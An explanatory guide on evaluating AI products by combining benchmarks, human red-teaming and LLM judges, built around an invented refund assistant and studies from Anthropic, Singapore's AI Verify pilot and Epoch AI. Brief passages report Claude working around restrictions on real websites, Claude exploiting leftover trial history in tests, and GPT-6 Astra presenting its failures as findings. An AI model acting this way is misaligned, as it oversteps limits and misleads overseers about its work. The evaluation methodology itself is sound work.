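# Combining Benchmarks, Human Red-Teaming and LLM Judges to Evaluate One AI Product

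## What is being tested, and the three main methods

Evaluating an AI product means finding out how well a system built on a language model does its job, and how it fails. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to respond to text with text of its own. Companies build these models into customer-service chatbots, search assistants and tools that summarise medical reports. Before release, someone has to decide whether the product is good enough for users.

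That decision is easier for conventional software, because the same input usually gives the same output and a programmer can specify the correct output in advance. A language model may answer the same question differently on two runs, and most questions have many acceptable answers. Companies deal with this in three main ways. They run fixed test sets, which are prepared cases with a rule for scoring them. They ask people to try to make the product fail or break its rules, which is called red-teaming. And they use a second large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, to grade more outputs than their staff could read.

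### The model and the product

An AI product is the whole system a user interacts with: the model (the trained program), the instructions that the company places in front of every conversation, the data the system looks up, the tools it can operate, the filters and the interface. Most published scores are for models alone. A public benchmark is a published set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare many models on equal terms. Researchers usually run it through the API, which lets other programs send text straight to a model.

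Such a score leaves out everything the company added. An airline's assistant built on an excellent model will still misinform passengers if it looks up last year's baggage rules. Conversely, a middling model may do well in a product that gives it the right document and uses ordinary code to block any payment above a limit.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on general-purpose chatbots. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, five times through the API and five times through the web page ordinary users see. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated runs agreed slightly more often. For ChatGPT, the drop from API to web page was about as large as the drop from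 GPT 5.4 to GPT 5.3. The researchers then tried to imitate the web page by adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API prompts and by varying the API's settings, but neither step reliably closed the gap.

Providers do not disclose which version of a model serves the web page, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models. But the researchers also switched off memory and, where they could, web search, to keep the comparison clean. Those features account for much of the difference between a product and its model, so a chatbot with everything switched on could differ more from the API score, in either direction.

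A dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows why it matters what is being tested. Before the US midterm elections, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven AI platforms, using questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, November 2026). The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on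 the web interface.

The objection was reasonable in principle. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) had described safeguards that include directing people to accurate voting information. If such a safeguard is built into the consumer app, a test through the API would miss it. But anyone can check the objection by repeating the test on the product itself, and the nonprofit reported that the problem persisted when this was done.

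A similar argument took place in 2024. Testers had put voters' questions to several models through developer interfaces, and their experts rated half of the responses inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message. *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), the testers' opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a Meta spokesperson's reply that "Llama 2 is a model for developers". In the version reprinted by the Las Vegas Sun, the testers granted that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as web chatbots, but pointed out that other services run on them. Llama 2 was indeed behind public chatbots at the time. Both sides had a point, because a bad answer from a model is a warning to everyone who builds on it but poor evidence of how often any one product will give that answer.

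The product may not be the same for every user, which complicates testing. For *AI and Elections*, States United asked election questions using a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. The platforms were inconsistent under every condition about sending voters to their state's official election website.

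A company testing its own product has an easier time than these outsiders because it can run the full system in a copy of the live environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide for developers, says it is essential that the system under test behave roughly like the one in production. Public benchmarks are still useful earlier, for drawing up a shortlist of models.

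### The parts of a test

A test case is one prepared situation with defined inputs and a standard for success. A trial is one attempt by the product at a test case. Testers run several trials of each case because the outputs vary, and a single pass rate understates how much this variation matters. If a product succeeds at a case three times in four, the chance that it succeeds in three trials in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%.

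The transcript is the full record of a trial, including messages and tool calls. The end state is what is true in the system after the trial (called the "outcome" in Anthropic's guide). The two can differ. For example, a flight-booking assistant may finish by telling the user that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation, and someone who reads only the transcript will mark that trial as a pass.

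A grader is anything that scores an output: code, an LLM judge or a person. One trial can have several graders. Anthropic describes a test where a frustrated customer wants a refund. Code checks that the trial ended with the refund processed and the ticket resolved. It also checks the transcript to confirm that the assistant verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within a limit of 100 and finished within ten turns. An LLM judge reads the same transcript to assess whether the assistant showed empathy, explained things clearly and agreed with the policy it looked up. The team can require the output to pass every grader, or combine the graders' scores and set a threshold.

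### What each method takes in and gives back

A team using a fixed test set runs the product on the same cases every time and records the pass rate. This rate measures how often the product succeeds at tasks somebody has already thought to write down. Because the cases stay the same, the team can compare this week's version with last week's, and code can often do the grading at almost no cost. The cases may come from a public benchmark or from a product-specific test set, which people write or sample for one product. Either way, the pass rate is only as good as the cases and the scoring rule. Anthropic describes a trial in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the user a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen, but the benchmark scored this as a failure.

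In red-teaming, the tester starts with a goal, such as getting the product to reveal confidential data, and chooses how to pursue it. The tester can lie, rephrase, build up pressure over many turns and change approach after each reply. The result is a collection of failures, each with a transcript that shows how it happened. The transcripts show that the product can fail, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use, because the tester was hunting for failures and most users are not. If ten out of fifty attacks succeed, that does not mean a fifth of customers will run into trouble.

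Hunting for failures is worthwhile because testing ordinary cases is a poor way to find rare ones. If a product does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, a test set of 300 such conversations has about a 3% chance of containing the failure. Catching a failure this rare with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 independent prompts. Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI, in a guest article for Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, puts the number at approximately 10,000, but that many would catch it only about 63% of the time. The higher number strengthens Mohiuddin's conclusion that blind testing in bulk is impractical.

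An LLM judge gives each existing output a score or a pass-or-fail verdict, using written instructions on what to look for and sometimes a reference answer. Teams use it to assess large numbers of open-ended outputs for qualities that code cannot easily check, such as whether a summary is complete or whether the tone suits an angry customer. A judge's verdicts can change from run to run and some are wrong, so teams compare a sample of them with human grades.

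### Inputs and grades are separate choices

The three methods do different jobs, although people often list them as alternatives. A team has to decide where the inputs come from and who grades the outputs. Red-teamers and fixed test sets both supply inputs, and a test set usually comes with a scoring rule. An LLM judge supplies grades, so it can be used only after another source has produced outputs.

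The two decisions are largely independent, so the methods are easy to combine. A week of red-teaming can produce more transcripts than the testers have time to read, and a judge can sort them so that people start with the likely rule-breaking. People can also grade the outputs from a fixed test set. In automated red-teaming, a language model supplies inputs by writing the attacks. This role is often confused with judging, but the two are separate even when the team uses the same model for both.

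### How common it is to combine methods

The best-documented set of cases comes from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. In February 2025 it launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations running generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to examine the application as well as the underlying model. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for outside users. Most testers used a few hundred test cases. The foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is evidence of how people test, but not of how well the tests worked.

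In the pilot's chart of test-data sources, 10 products used simulation (generated edge cases without hostile intent), 9 used use-case-specific data, 7 used red-teaming and 5 used benchmarks. The report's text instead names use-case data as the most common source, but the two categories differ by only one product and are hard to separate, because some of the use-case data was also synthetic. The chart counts 31 uses across 17 products, or nearly two sources each. At Changi Airport, for instance, one firm simulated travellers with different personas while another attacked the same chatbot. The second firm used an automated tool, so the figure of 7 overstates how many products faced human red-teamers alone. Testers used benchmarks mostly for general risks such as toxic content, and not to check answers drawn from a company's internal documents.

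The AI Verify Foundation also counted how many products used each type of grader, and these figures disagree too. In the table, 14 products used human review, 13 used LLM judges and 9 used rule-based code, while fewer still used text-similarity measures or smaller models. The accompanying text gives 14 for LLM judges, 13 for human review and 10 for rule-based code. Either way, at least 10 of the 17 products must have used both human and LLM graders.

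In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey, which they shared through industry events, an online course and professional networks. They kept 86 of the 306 respondents, those whose systems were in production or in a pilot phase. Human checks were the most common form of evaluation, at 74%, followed by LLM judges at 52% and rules at 42%.

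Those percentages are imprecise. Every question was optional and only 31 people answered this one, so they represent about 23, 16 and 13 people. Sampling error alone would allow the 74% to lie anywhere from the high fifties to the mid-eighties. "Human" also covers experts and users who approve an agent's work in live operation, which differs from grading a test before release.

Thirty-nine percent said that they combined a judge with human checks. In the interviews, every team that used a judge paired it with people, for example by sending low-confidence outputs to experts and sampling the rest. Fixed tests were much rarer. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on randomly assigned real users. Both studies therefore suggest that pairing a judge with human graders is common,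 but there is little evidence that companies routinely use all three methods on one product.

The comparison below draws on the strengths and weaknesses that Anthropic and the AI Verify Foundation list. The speeds are rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | Cost | Speed | Coverage | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | High to build, low to rerun, with regular upkeep | Minutes to hours, after every change if need be | Known tasks, the same each time | Situations that nobody wrote down |
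| Human red-teaming | High in every round, since it needs skilled people | Days to weeks | Deep on the chosen targets, patchy elsewhere | How often ordinary users would meet the failure |
| LLM judge | More than code and much less than people, plus human grades to check it | Minutes to hours | Many open-ended outputs, from whatever inputs the team supplies | End states that the transcript misreports, and errors the judge shares with the product's model |

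## Defining a good result before testing

A team needs to decide what a good result is before it can choose sensibly among these methods. It has to define the intended outcome (the effect the product should have in the world), the construct (the quality it wants to assess), the measurement (a procedure that turns the construct into something people can observe) and the criterion (the level on that measurement that counts as good enough). *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) provides the last three definitions and notes that people often conflate these terms.

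An online shop's refund assistant, invented for this example, chats with customers who want their money back, verifies their identity, applies the shop's refund policy and issues refunds of up to $100. Larger claims go to staff. The shop wants entitled customers to get their money without staff help and nobody else to get any. It sets two criteria for release. The assistant must handle at least 90% of conversations acceptably, and it must not issue a refund to any unverified customer. One such refund blocks the release, however good the other results are.

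### From outcome to criterion

"Acceptably" could mean many things. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest borrowing a four-level method that social scientists use for contested ideas such as democracy or media bias. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer could see. Measurement instruments, such as instructions for human graders or a scoring rule, apply that definition, and the measurements are the results they produce.

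The running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every kind of insult. To systematize it, a team might pick certain groups, such as people with disabilities, and list the patterns of language that researchers associate with demeaning text, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. The score is the number of times these patterns occur. The team waits until it has defined the score to decide who will do the counting (linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers) and write their instructions.

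The shop can define acceptable handling in the same way. Managers may care about cost, customers about speed and courtesy, and the fraud team about false claims. Suppose they agree on three requirements. The assistant must make the decision the policy requires (pay, refuse or pass to staff), what it tells the customer must match what happened, and its explanation must be clear and civil. A conversation is acceptable only if it meets all three. This definition settles cases that a looser one would leave to each grader. If the assistant passes an entitled customer's $40 claim to staff, the customer may be happy, but the conversation fails because the shop wanted the assistant to pay such claims itself.

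Agreeing on the definition before building grading tools also lets more people take part. A customer-service manager can object to a sentence in plain English much more easily than to a grading script.

Machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping that define a stereotype only loosely. Crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding of the term and could disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, so it is hard to tell what a score on either benchmark means. Similarly, people read scores on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath as measures of "mathematical reasoning", although MATH was designed to test problem-solving and FrontierMath was designed with contributions to mathematical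 research in mind.

The other steps are just as easy to skip. A shop that forgets its intended outcome might measure the share of conversations that end without staff help, because its software already records this. An assistant that refused every claim could score 100%. A team without a criterion gets a number that nobody acts on. In van der Maden's study, one practitioner's colleagues would not say what they would do about a score of 0.5.

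A team can follow every step and still end up with a poor measurement. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for checking one, and several apply to the refund assistant. The scores should roughly agree with the grades that experienced refund staff give the same conversations (convergent validity). They should not simply track politeness, which is a different quality (discriminant validity). Conversations with low scores should lead to more complaints (predictive validity). The team should also consider how people will act because of the measurement (consequential validity). If every handover to staff counted as a failure, developers might build an assistant that avoids handing over customers it cannot help.

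The paper supports its argument with examples but does not test whether teams that follow the framework build better products. The researchers also acknowledge that better measurements will not necessarily improve how AI systems are developed. Still, writing the definition down takes little effort, and others now recommend it for LLM judges in particular. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation templates, asks anyone using a judge to record the systematized concept, how they put it into practice and where that falls short. It also warns against letting the judge's abilities determine what gets tested.

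### Choosing risks and metrics

Companies in the Singapore pilot found it hard to decide what to test. Public lists of AI risks are long, many of the products did jobs that nobody had tried to automate before, and free text rarely has one right answer. The AI Verify Foundation describes two ways the companies narrowed down what to test.

Some teams started from a comprehensive list of risks, often one mapped to regulations, and rated how much each risk mattered for their product. The consultancy PwC did this with Standard Chartered, whose product drafts emails for wealth managers to send to clients. One of the top-rated risks was breaking the rules on investment advice. Other teams, including Fourtitude and Changi Airport, started from what the company and the people affected cared about most, and left the regulatory frameworks for later. Fourtitude, which offers a customer-service chatbot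 to public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, was worried about content that might offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities.

According to the foundation, working from the full list of risks gives more reassurance where compliance matters. Starting from stakeholders' concerns is often faster, but the team may have to justify its decisions afterwards. Without test results, the pilot cannot show which approach misses fewer risks. Both of its examples of the faster approach were public chatbots, so the kind of product may have influenced the choice of approach. Inaccuracy was the most common risk in the foundation's count, at 15 of the 17 products, followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use case, at nine each.

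A team can use both approaches together. The refund shop's managers would think of fraud straight away because it costs them money, but they might need a list to remember that the assistant could also reveal one customer's address to another.

Each risk then needs a metric, and a metric's name can be misleading. Many testing tools offer a "faithfulness" score, which compares a product's answer with the documents it was given. The foundation warns that "faithfulness" can mean either that the documents support the answer or merely that they do not contradict it. If the refund assistant promises that the money will arrive within three days, and the policy does not mention timing, the promise fails under the first meaning but passes under the second. Only the first meaning is therefore safe for a shop that has to keep its assistant's promises.

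The AI Verify Foundation's other example, *CGH x Softserve* (2025), describes a tool at Changi General Hospital that summarises reports of colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) and of the tissue samples taken during them. The tool extracts facts such as the number, size and tissue type of any polyps (growths) and recommends follow-up surveillance for the patient. A standard metric for summaries may give every key fact equal weight. A summary with nine out of ten facts right would then score 90%, even if the tenth was the number of polyps and the error made the whole summary unusable. The testing firm, SoftServe, also compared the extracted facts with an expert's version and used ordinary code to work out which recommendation followed from those facts under the medical guideline.

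The refund shop would have the same problem if it put the identity check on a ten-item checklist and averaged the items. A conversation that ended with a refund to a stranger could score 90%. That is why the identity rule is a hard limit and is kept out of the average. *AI Evals*, an online guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, similarly suggests separate pass rates for checks that should block a release and for problems the company can tolerate.

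Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes video-editing software, tests its editing agent on three criteria: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". Descript's product team defined them. People did the grading at first, and LLM judges later took over, with periodic checks against human grades. Anthropic does not report how well this worked, but the criteria are easy to adapt. For the refund assistant, they might become never paying an unverified customer, making the right decision and explaining it well. Scoring each one separately prevents a good explanation from making up for a wrong decision.

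### Matching each criterion to a method

With the criteria settled, the shop can decide where the inputs for each will come from and who or what will grade the outputs.

| Requirement | Criterion | Inputs | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision under the policy | Part of the 90% | Product-specific test set | Code that compares the end state with the known right decision |
| Accurate, clear and civil messages | Part of the 90% | The same conversations | LLM judge, checked against human grades |
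| No refund to an unverified customer | Hard limit: none at all | The test set, plus human red-teaming | Code that compares refunds with identity-check records |
| Entitled customers get their money without staff help, and others get none | Intended outcome, which the shop can only observe after release | Real conversations | Refund, handover and complaint records, plus A/B tests |

Code can grade the decision because whoever writes a test case also records the right answer. If the case describes a verified customer with a valid $40 claim, the end state should show a $40 refund. Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever it is sufficient. Real conversations have no recorded answer, but an LLM judge given the policy can still grade the decision, though less reliably.

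The test set needs customers who should get a refund and customers who should not. If nine in ten test customers were entitled to one, an assistant that paid everybody would make the right decision 90% of the time. Anthropic similarly found that its tests for web search in its chatbot had to include both questions that needed a search and questions that did not. The shop should therefore report wrongful payments and wrongful refusals separately, as well as the overall rate. Changi Airport's testers tracked wrongful refusals by measuring how many refused requests the chatbot should have answered.

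An LLM judge grades the messages because code cannot easily check whether an explanation is clear and civil. The judge needs the refund record as well as the chat, or it may pass a message that wrongly promises a refund.

Ordinary test cases are not enough to test the hard limit, because most customers in a test set cooperate. Red-teamers can imitate a fraudster who claims the check has already been done or pleads an emergency, and a single success shows that the assistant can break the rule. Their success rate is irrelevant to the 90% criterion, which concerns ordinary customers.

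"Unverified" needs a definition too. If it means that the customer had not passed the shop's identity check before the refund, code can determine this from the records. But a thief who passes the check with stolen details would then count as verified, so the shop has to test separately for that weakness in the check. The $100 ceiling is simpler because the payment software can reject any larger amount, and a conventional software test can confirm that it does.

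Public benchmarks do not appear in the table, because none of them contains the shop's refund policy.

### Criteria first or outputs first

A team could write a specification like this before the assistant exists. Practitioners disagree about whether it should.

Anthropic favours "eval-driven development", in which a team builds tests for a planned ability before the product can pass them. It argues that two engineers can read the same product description and interpret unusual cases differently, and that writing tests forces them to agree on how the product should handle those cases. Teams that wait too long have to work out what success means from a system that is already live.

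*AI Evals* answers "Generally no" to the question of whether teams should work this way. Husain and Shankar, who have taught the subject to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, argue that these products can fail in too many ways for anyone to predict. Tests written in advance target imagined errors, and reviewers who are busy with a checklist overlook whatever is not on it. They recommend starting with "error analysis", in which someone who knows the users reads at least 30 complete records of conversations, makes free-form notes on anything that looks wrong and then groups the notes into types of failure. That person keeps reading until nothing new turns up, usually at about 100 records. The team writes detailed criteria only after that. In one of their examples, a support agent passes refund requests to a person, exactly as the policy requires, and the team may realise how frustrating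 this is for customers only after reading a few of the conversations.

In practice the two camps are closer than this suggests. Anthropic also advises teams to draw their first 20 to 50 test cases from real failures and to read transcripts regularly. *AI Evals* makes an exception for known constraints, such as never mentioning a competitor. The refund shop's identity rule is one such constraint, so both camps would let the team write it down at the start. They disagree about qualities like acceptable handling.

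The best-known evidence for reading outputs first is *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). Shankar also co-wrote *AI Evals*, so the advice and this evidence are not independent. The researchers gave nine industry practitioners a tool that suggested criteria, asked them to grade outputs as good or bad, and used their grades to select automated checks. The task supplied was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants had started by grading outputs instead of choosing criteria, but they too kept refining their criteria as they graded more.

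Two participants required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, both wanted to relax it to most entities. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict for the purpose, or they may have lowered the standard to suit the model. The study did not check whether the later criteria were better, so it is unclear which explanation is right. The study was also small, its sessions lasted about an hour, and most participants used the task as given.

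Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) studied the problem more systematically in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services, and also tested five language models. Everyone wrote criteria for three requests, such as one for weight-loss advice, before seeing any answers. They then read three AI-generated answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria.

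Drift appeared again, and some of it was clearly useful. One dietitian ruled out two diets after an answer recommended them. But all the groups' criteria also converged on features that happened to be in the answers, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the text was easy to understand before they saw any answers, but an average of 4.2 each afterwards. The average number of new criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, although the earlier ones still stood.

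The researchers compare this to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data instead of the general pattern. They advise experts to write their criteria before seeing any output, then check later for errors and omissions. Their experiment does not fully establish the cause, because no group got a second round without seeing the answers. Some people might have thought of new criteria anyway. The researchers also did not test whether either set of criteria led to more reliable grades.

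Both studies therefore support revising criteria after reading outputs, but neither shows that a team should start without any. The refund shop could have its customer-service experts draft the three requirements first, then revise them after reading conversations. For each change, the shop should ask whether the reason is the outcome it wants or just what the assistant tends to do. If customers keep giving up because the assistant asks for the order number three times, a new requirement is justified, since those customers are not getting their money. But reviewers would be lowering the standard if they stopped expecting reasons for a refusal because the assistant seldom gives any.

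Notes on failures also have to be turned into a scoring rule. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for building such rules, argues that criteria have to combine into a rule that covers every input, including the ones that looked fine. The shop's rule, for example, has to cover conversations where the decision is right but the explanation is muddled, which fail under the definition above. The rule's wording may need more work once an LLM judge starts to apply it. In a project described in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts compared a judge's scores with their own views of a chatbot's answers, and the disagreements led them to clarify the criteria and adjust the scales.

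Standards that change during testing make it hard to compare versions of a product, so the shop should settle its criteria before the test that decides the release. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two rounds. The researchers corrected for drift by including a control idea in both rounds and subtracting any change in its rating from each person's second-round scores. The shop could check for drift in a similar way by mixing previously graded conversations in with the new ones. If the pass rate for a new version rises by five points, but the pass rate for the old conversations has also risen by five points, more lenient grading explains the improvement.

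## Benchmarks and product-specific test sets

Once the shop has settled its criteria, it has to choose a model for its assistant. Building a prototype on every available model would take too long. Public benchmarks can cut the list to three or four, because somebody else has already written the tasks, run the models and published the scores.

Benchmarks that resemble the product's work are the most useful for this. The refund shop could look at τ-Bench or its successor, τ²-Bench, which simulate customer support for retailers and airlines. One language model plays the customer while the model under test handles the request. Some leaderboards also list cost and speed, which can separate models with equal scores. When Kryukov and Petrov (2026) compared 17 models on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each passed 58 of 63 runs. Fable's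 runs cost $75 in total, compared with $120 for Opus's, and typically took a little over half as long.

Benchmarks also work for risks that vary little between products. The AI Verify Foundation reports that in the Singapore pilot, the testing firm AIDX ran general content-safety benchmarks on a health chatbot. Abusive language is just as unacceptable from a refund assistant, so the shop could use the same prompts. It should run them on the finished assistant, not just the model.

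### Why the benchmark leader may do worse on the job

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index. Epoch also gave these two models and four others tasks from its staff's work, and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met that standard. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. Someone choosing between the two from the index alone would not have known that Fable was much better at Epoch's work.

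In an earlier round, the two companies' previous models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had instead tied at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, and one attempt per task. With so few tasks, a single one can move a model's average by up to nine points, so gaps between models are rough estimates.

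A score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to assess an employee's work, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every one of those outputs. In one task, GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment and set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

Rankings depend on the tasks tested. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. Their order is the reverse of Epoch's hand-graded one, but both can be right because they cover different work. Rankings also differ within Epoch's index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6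 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company building a coding assistant could therefore pick the wrong model from the overall score.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Benchmark designers often want to separate new models from old ones, which requires a different level of difficulty from comparing models with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. In Epoch's October round, models did better on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones that needed judgement. Benchmarks may therefore best predict performance for products whose tasks are equally well defined, although a test using one company's tasks cannot establish that.

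The shop should use the leaderboard to drop the clearly weak models. A model two points behind the leader should stay on the shortlist, and the shop should use its own test set to choose from that list.

### Building a product-specific test set

Anthropic advises developers to start with the checks they already do by hand before each release, then go through the bug tracker and support queue, prioritizing the failures that matter most to users. A new product has no such records. Most companies in the Singapore pilot had little historical data, so several testers made realistic substitutes. One testing firm, Verify AI, had a language model write questions based on the document behind a road-safety chatbot. Another, Resaro, took 100 typical queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant and added numerical and logical errors to them.

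The refund shop has a better source in the refund requests its staff have been answering for years. Questions generated from a policy tend to repeat the policy's wording. A real customer is more likely to write "kettle came smashed, want my money" than to ask about the conditions for returning damaged goods.

Test cases drawn from past failures need to be kept separate from cases drawn at random. Past failures are harder than ordinary requests, so the pass rate on them will usually underestimate how well the assistant serves ordinary customers. Because the shop's 90% criterion is about ordinary customers, the shop needs a random sample of real requests to estimate that rate, plus a collection of difficult cases, to which it can add whatever its red-teamers find.

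Each case should contain enough information for two experts, working separately, to reach the same verdict. For the smashed kettle, the shop has to specify the price, the delivery date, the contents of the order database and whether the customer can pass the identity check. If the policy allows 30 days for returns and the case has no delivery date, nobody can know whether the assistant should give a refund. Anthropic gives a similar example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks on a computer. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests look in only one place, a model could write a correct script and still fail.

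The next step is to write a reference solution, a known good result that passes every grader. An experienced member of the refund team could handle the kettle case by hand in a copy of the shop's system, and the developers could then run the graders on the result. If the graders reject it, either the case or the graders are faulty. Anthropic also warns that when a leading model fails a case in every trial, even after 100 attempts, the case is usually broken.

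The set also needs both customers who should get a refund and customers who should not. Getting such a balance right can take time. For web search, Anthropic revised both its chatbot's instructions and the tests many times. The refund shop can write its cases in pairs that differ in one fact. For example, the kettle's owner passes the identity check and should get $40, while someone with the same story fails it and should get nothing. A wrong result in either case then points to how the assistant handles identity.

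Code grades the end state of the kettle case by checking that the payment system contains exactly one refund of $40 to the right customer. Anthropic found that also requiring a particular sequence of steps makes tests too rigid, because models regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated. The identity check is an exception, because the shop requires the assistant to verify the customer before paying the refund. The assistant may still look up the policy before or after asking for the order number.

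Anthropic also recommends partial credit. An assistant that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is closer to working than one that fails at the first step. Partial credit helps developers see progress, but it should not count towards the shop's 90%, because the customer in that example still hasn't received the refund.

### Giving each trial a clean environment

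Every trial should start from the same state. If the first trial refunds the kettle and nobody resets the database, the assistant in the second trial will correctly refuse to refund it again, and the grader will record a failure. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of code changes from previous trials. A shared fault, such as too little memory on the test machine, can make many trials fail together, which looks like repeated evidence of a weakness the product does not have.

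The test environment should resemble the live one without being connected to it. The refund assistant needs a payment system that behaves like the real one but moves no money, and email addresses that belong to nobody. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

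### Capability suites and regression suites

Teams use test cases for two purposes that call for different pass rates. A capability suite contains tasks that the product still often fails. Anthropic recommends starting it at a low pass rate to leave room to measure improvement. A regression suite contains cases the product already passes, and the team reruns it after each change to detect any decline. Its pass rate should stay close to 100%.

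Suppose the refund assistant cannot yet reliably handle orders paid for partly with a gift card. The developers write 20 such cases, and the assistant passes five. After they rewrite its instructions, it reliably passes 19, and those 19 can move to the regression suite. Keeping the two suites separate matters because a combined average could rise when the assistant passes 14 more gift-card cases, even if it starts giving the wrong answer to ten customers with simple claims.

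A case in the regression suite can fail even if the latest change broke nothing. If the suite has 100 cases and the assistant passes each of them 98% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one will fail in each run. The team should rerun the failed case several times on both the old and new versions before undoing the change. But a single refund to an unverified customer is enough to block the release, however rarely it recurs.

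The suites also make changing models faster. Anthropic says that teams with good tests can upgrade in days, while others spend weeks testing. As a model seller, Anthropic benefits when customers upgrade, but the reasoning applies whichever company's model the shop switches to.

### Repeated trials

When a product tries the same case k times, pass@k is the probability that at least one trial succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the product passes a case 75% of the time, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, the 42% given earlier.

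Pass@k suits a tool whose user can generate several answers and keep one that works. A customer wants the refund assistant to be right on the first try every time, so pass^k is more relevant to the shop. For fraud, pass@k is more relevant, because a fraudster can keep trying and needs only one success. If a trick works 1% of the time, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting paid.

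Raising the overall pass rate to the power k gives the correct pass^k only if every case is equally difficult. In Kryukov and Petrov's results, Fable 5.1 attempted each of 21 tasks three times and passed 92% of the 63 runs. Cubing that rate gives 78%, but the true share of tasks it passed every time is 86% or 90%. It passed 20 of the tasks at least once, so the remaining task accounts for three of its five failures. The other two failures must have fallen on one or two tasks, which leaves 18 or 19 that it passed on all three attempts.

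This kind of clustering helps developers, who can concentrate on a few bad cases, but it is worse for the affected customers. If a refund assistant always fails people who paid by gift card, retrying won't help them.

### How precise a pass rate is

Suppose 270 of 300 randomly sampled conversations are acceptable, exactly the 90% the shop requires. Another 300 conversations would probably give a slightly different pass rate. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of conversations. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1/300), or 1.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 87% to 93%.

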